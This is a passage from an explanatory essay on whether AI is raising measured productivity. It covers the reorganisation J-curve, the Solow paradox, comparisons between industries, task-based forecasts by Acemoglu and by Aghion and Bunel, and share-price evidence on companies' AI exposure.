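| Before | $1,600,000 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Year 1 | $1,440,000 | $90 | $160,000 | $100 |
| Year 2 | $1,488,000 | $93 | $160,000 | $103 |
| Year 3 | $1,696,000 | $106 | $0 | $106 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year because staff spend part of their time on a reorganisation that isn't counted as output. In the third year they go back to translating full time, and measured productivity rises by 14%. If the reorganisation were counted as output, the rise would be only 3%.

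Total factor productivity can mislead for longer. From the third year on, the agency earns an extra $96,000 a year from the $320,000 of time it put into reorganising. Statisticians don't record that time as capital, so the whole $96,000 looks like a gain that cost nothing.

For the computer age, Imas cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that counting the unmeasured investment tied to software and hardware would raise the level of American total factor productivity by 15.9%. This large correction built up over a long time. Spread over 20 years, for example, it would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

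Furman sees the same pattern among firms today. Some have assigned many people to find uses for AI but have little to show for it yet, which lowers their productivity. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. As more firms join that last group, he expects national productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, far short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

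The size of the national dip depends on how much time goes into reorganising and whether that amount is still growing. If the share of all working hours spent reorganising rises from zero to 1% over two years, measured growth is half a percentage point lower in each year. If the share then stays at 1%, growth returns to normal. Growth rises above normal only when the share falls.

The J-curve is plausible, and surveys give it some support. Only 36% of workers in one survey that Imas cites felt properly trained to use AI, which suggests that much of the investment is still to come. But the explanation is hard to disprove, because economists can attribute weak productivity to ongoing investment and strong productivity to investment that has worked. To test it, they would need to measure the hours that firms spend on reorganising and check whether the firms that spent the most hours become more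 productive than the others a few years later.

### The Solow paradox

People who expect AI to have a delayed effect on productivity usually point to computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". According to Frey, output per hour then grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, before the surge faded. It was the only such surge since productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s.

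ChatGPT is only four years old, so by that standard the lack of a clear effect is unremarkable. But one precedent can't show that the delay will end in productivity gains, since a technology that never raises productivity would also show no clear effect in its early years. Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did, because he thinks it automates a different kind of work and creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. Slower code review at software firms using agents is one example.

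When the productivity growth driven by computers slowed after 2004, some economists suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits of the internet and smartphones. The measurement errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Syverson calculated that by 2015 the slowdown had reduced US output by at least $2.7 trillion a year, far more than published estimates of what free digital services were worth to their users.

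Bad measurement also can't explain a slowdown unless statisticians start missing more growth than before. If they missed half a percentage point of annual growth both before and after 2004, true growth was higher in both periods but slowed by just as much.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Even if the whole consumer surplus in the Stanford surveys counted as output, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth since ChatGPT's release.

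### Whether industries that use more AI grow faster

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should be speeding up more in industries that use AI heavily than in others. As with firms, economists have to compare each industry with its own past, because productivity has always grown faster in some industries.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it did before, and much faster than in the whole economy. Payment records also show that the information sector is the only one where heavy AI buyers are hiring significantly more, so it is the natural place to look first for AI's effect on productivity.

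Two features of the sector weaken the result. The sector sells AI as well as using it, so AI sales alone could raise its output per hour. Mihov also says that technology companies hired too many people during and after the pandemic and are now using AI as an excuse for layoffs. If a company lays off staff it never needed, its output per hour rises even without AI.

Manufacturing provides a rough check, since manufacturers spend far less on AI per employee than professional firms do. Their productivity rose by 0.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for nonfarm business as a whole, which fits an AI effect. The contrast is weaker over a longer period. Since the end of 2019, manufacturing productivity has grown by 0.5% a year, up from 0.1% in the previous business cycle, while growth in nonfarm business rose from 1.5% to 2.1%. An improvement of 0.4 points in an industry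 that uses little AI suggests that much of the 0.6-point improvement in nonfarm business has some other cause. The comparison is approximate because the Bureau measures manufacturing output differently.

Finance chiefs' answers about AI's effects on revenue and employment imply productivity gains in 2025 of about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The 0.4-point difference is too small to detect in one year of industry data.

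Researchers also have to use value added rather than sales. In the second quarter of 2026, the real gross output of American industries, which includes what firms sell to one another, grew at an annual rate of 5.0%, while GDP grew 2.2%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Among private service industries, gross output grew 6.0% and value added 2.5%. Firms were evidently buying much more from other firms, and AI and cloud computing may account for some of the increase, though the release doesn't break the purchases down.

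Statistical agencies don't yet collect figures on how much AI each industry buys, so researchers have to rely on adoption surveys or guess at an industry's AI use from the kinds of jobs it has.

### Building a forecast from tasks

Other economists work upwards from individual tasks instead of looking for AI in past data. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula and reach very different answers:

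gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of work AI could help with × part of it worth doing with AI × labour saved per task × labour's share of costs

This is Hulten's theorem applied to tasks, with each saving weighted by spending on the work concerned.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu took it that AI could help with about 20% of work and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years. The saving of 27% is an average from two early experiments, in writing and customer support. With labour making up about 53% of costs, the result is

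0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate is 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much, and their range runs from 0.07 to 1.24.

Assumptions need not be extreme to close a tenfold gap. The second column below uses made-up inputs that produce a result close to Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate.

| | Acemoglu | Higher inputs | Effect on the result |
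|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could help with | 20% | 60% | × 3.0 |
| Part worth doing with AI within ten years | 23% | 50% | × 2.2 |
| Labour saved per task | 27% | 40% | × 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53% | 53% | × 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.4% | × 9.6 |

Acemoglu's 23% looks out of date. It came from a study of whether automating visual tasks, such as inspecting products, was cost-effective at the time. The price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen by at least 70% a year, and agents can now do long tasks that the chatbots of 2023 could not do. The 20% is probably too low for the same reasons.

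The saving per task is harder to judge. Newer models save more time on many tasks, but much of that time can be lost before it leads to more finished work. At the 718 software firms, agents raised the number of code changes by a fifth without a detectable rise in completed work. If half of the time saved were lost in this way, the higher estimate would fall from 6.4% to 3.2%. The cost of AI should also be subtracted from the saving. The early experiments could mostly ignore it because a chatbot cost so little.

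The formula covers only work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific research, where Imas expects some of the largest gains. This makes Acemoglu's number a poor upper limit. Furman's forecast of an extra point a year is a judgement about labour productivity, not a result of this formula, but it would require even larger gains than those in the second column.

The forecasts also differ in how soon anyone could check them. An effect of 0.07 points a year would never stand out from the revisions. If Furman is right and growth settles at around 2.5%, the difference from the 1.5% of the 2010s should be clear within several years.

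### What share prices add

Investors put money on such forecasts, so some economists look for AI's effects in share prices. In their study of 380 trillion tokens, Borri and colleagues compared growth in AI use with the returns on American shares from January 2024 to April 2026. They proceeded as follows:

1. They measured the weekly growth of tokens, dollars spent and active users on OpenRouter, and combined the three into one index of growth in AI use.
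2. For each listed company, they estimated how strongly its share price tended to move with that index. They call this the company's AI exposure.
3. They sorted companies into five groups by exposure and compared the groups' later returns, giving larger companies more weight.

The most exposed fifth outperformed the least exposed fifth by about 0.60 percentage points a week (0.64 in an earlier version of the paper). If that continued for a year, it would compound to about 37%.

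The boom in technology shares doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. When Borri and colleagues recalculated exposure after allowing for the returns on semiconductor companies, the gap shrank to 0.35 points a week. It was 0.34 points when they left out the weeks in which leading developers released new models. The gap was 0.52 points when they measured exposure using closed models, compared with 0.23 using open ones. So growth in AI use seems to be related to something investors care about, at least in this period and among OpenRouter's unusual customers.

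A company's share price can rise without any increase in its output, because the price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year, and investors expect that to continue forever and discount future profits at 10% a year. The company is worth $100 million. If investors come to believe that AI will raise its profits to $12 million a year from the third year on, its value rises immediately to about $116.5 million, even though it has produced nothing extra and the investors may be wrong.

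The method also doesn't identify which companies use AI. A company counts as exposed if its shares moved with AI use, whether it buys tokens, sells chips or merely attracts investors excited about AI. A new model can raise use on OpenRouter and lift share prices in the same week. Borri and colleagues accept that their result may reflect investors changing their minds about which companies AI will help or harm. It may also be a reward for holding riskier shares.

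Investors can predict profits correctly without predicting national productivity. A company can become more profitable by taking customers from a rival, as with the two translation agencies. Investors would be right to bid up its shares even though the economy gained nothing.

An industry's exposure and its output can differ widely. Borri and colleagues found that retail had the most positive exposure of any industry, but in the second quarter of 2026, shortly after their data end, retail trade was among the industries that held back American GDP growth most. Investors may still be right about retailers, but their optimism came before any gain in output.

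Another study, which Borri and colleagues cite, found that shares in companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI rose by about 5% relative to others after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any company could have used it to produce more. Share prices can also fall much faster than output per hour can. Yicai reported that the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion of market value in one day, 23 July 2026, as investors worried about the cost of the AI build-out.
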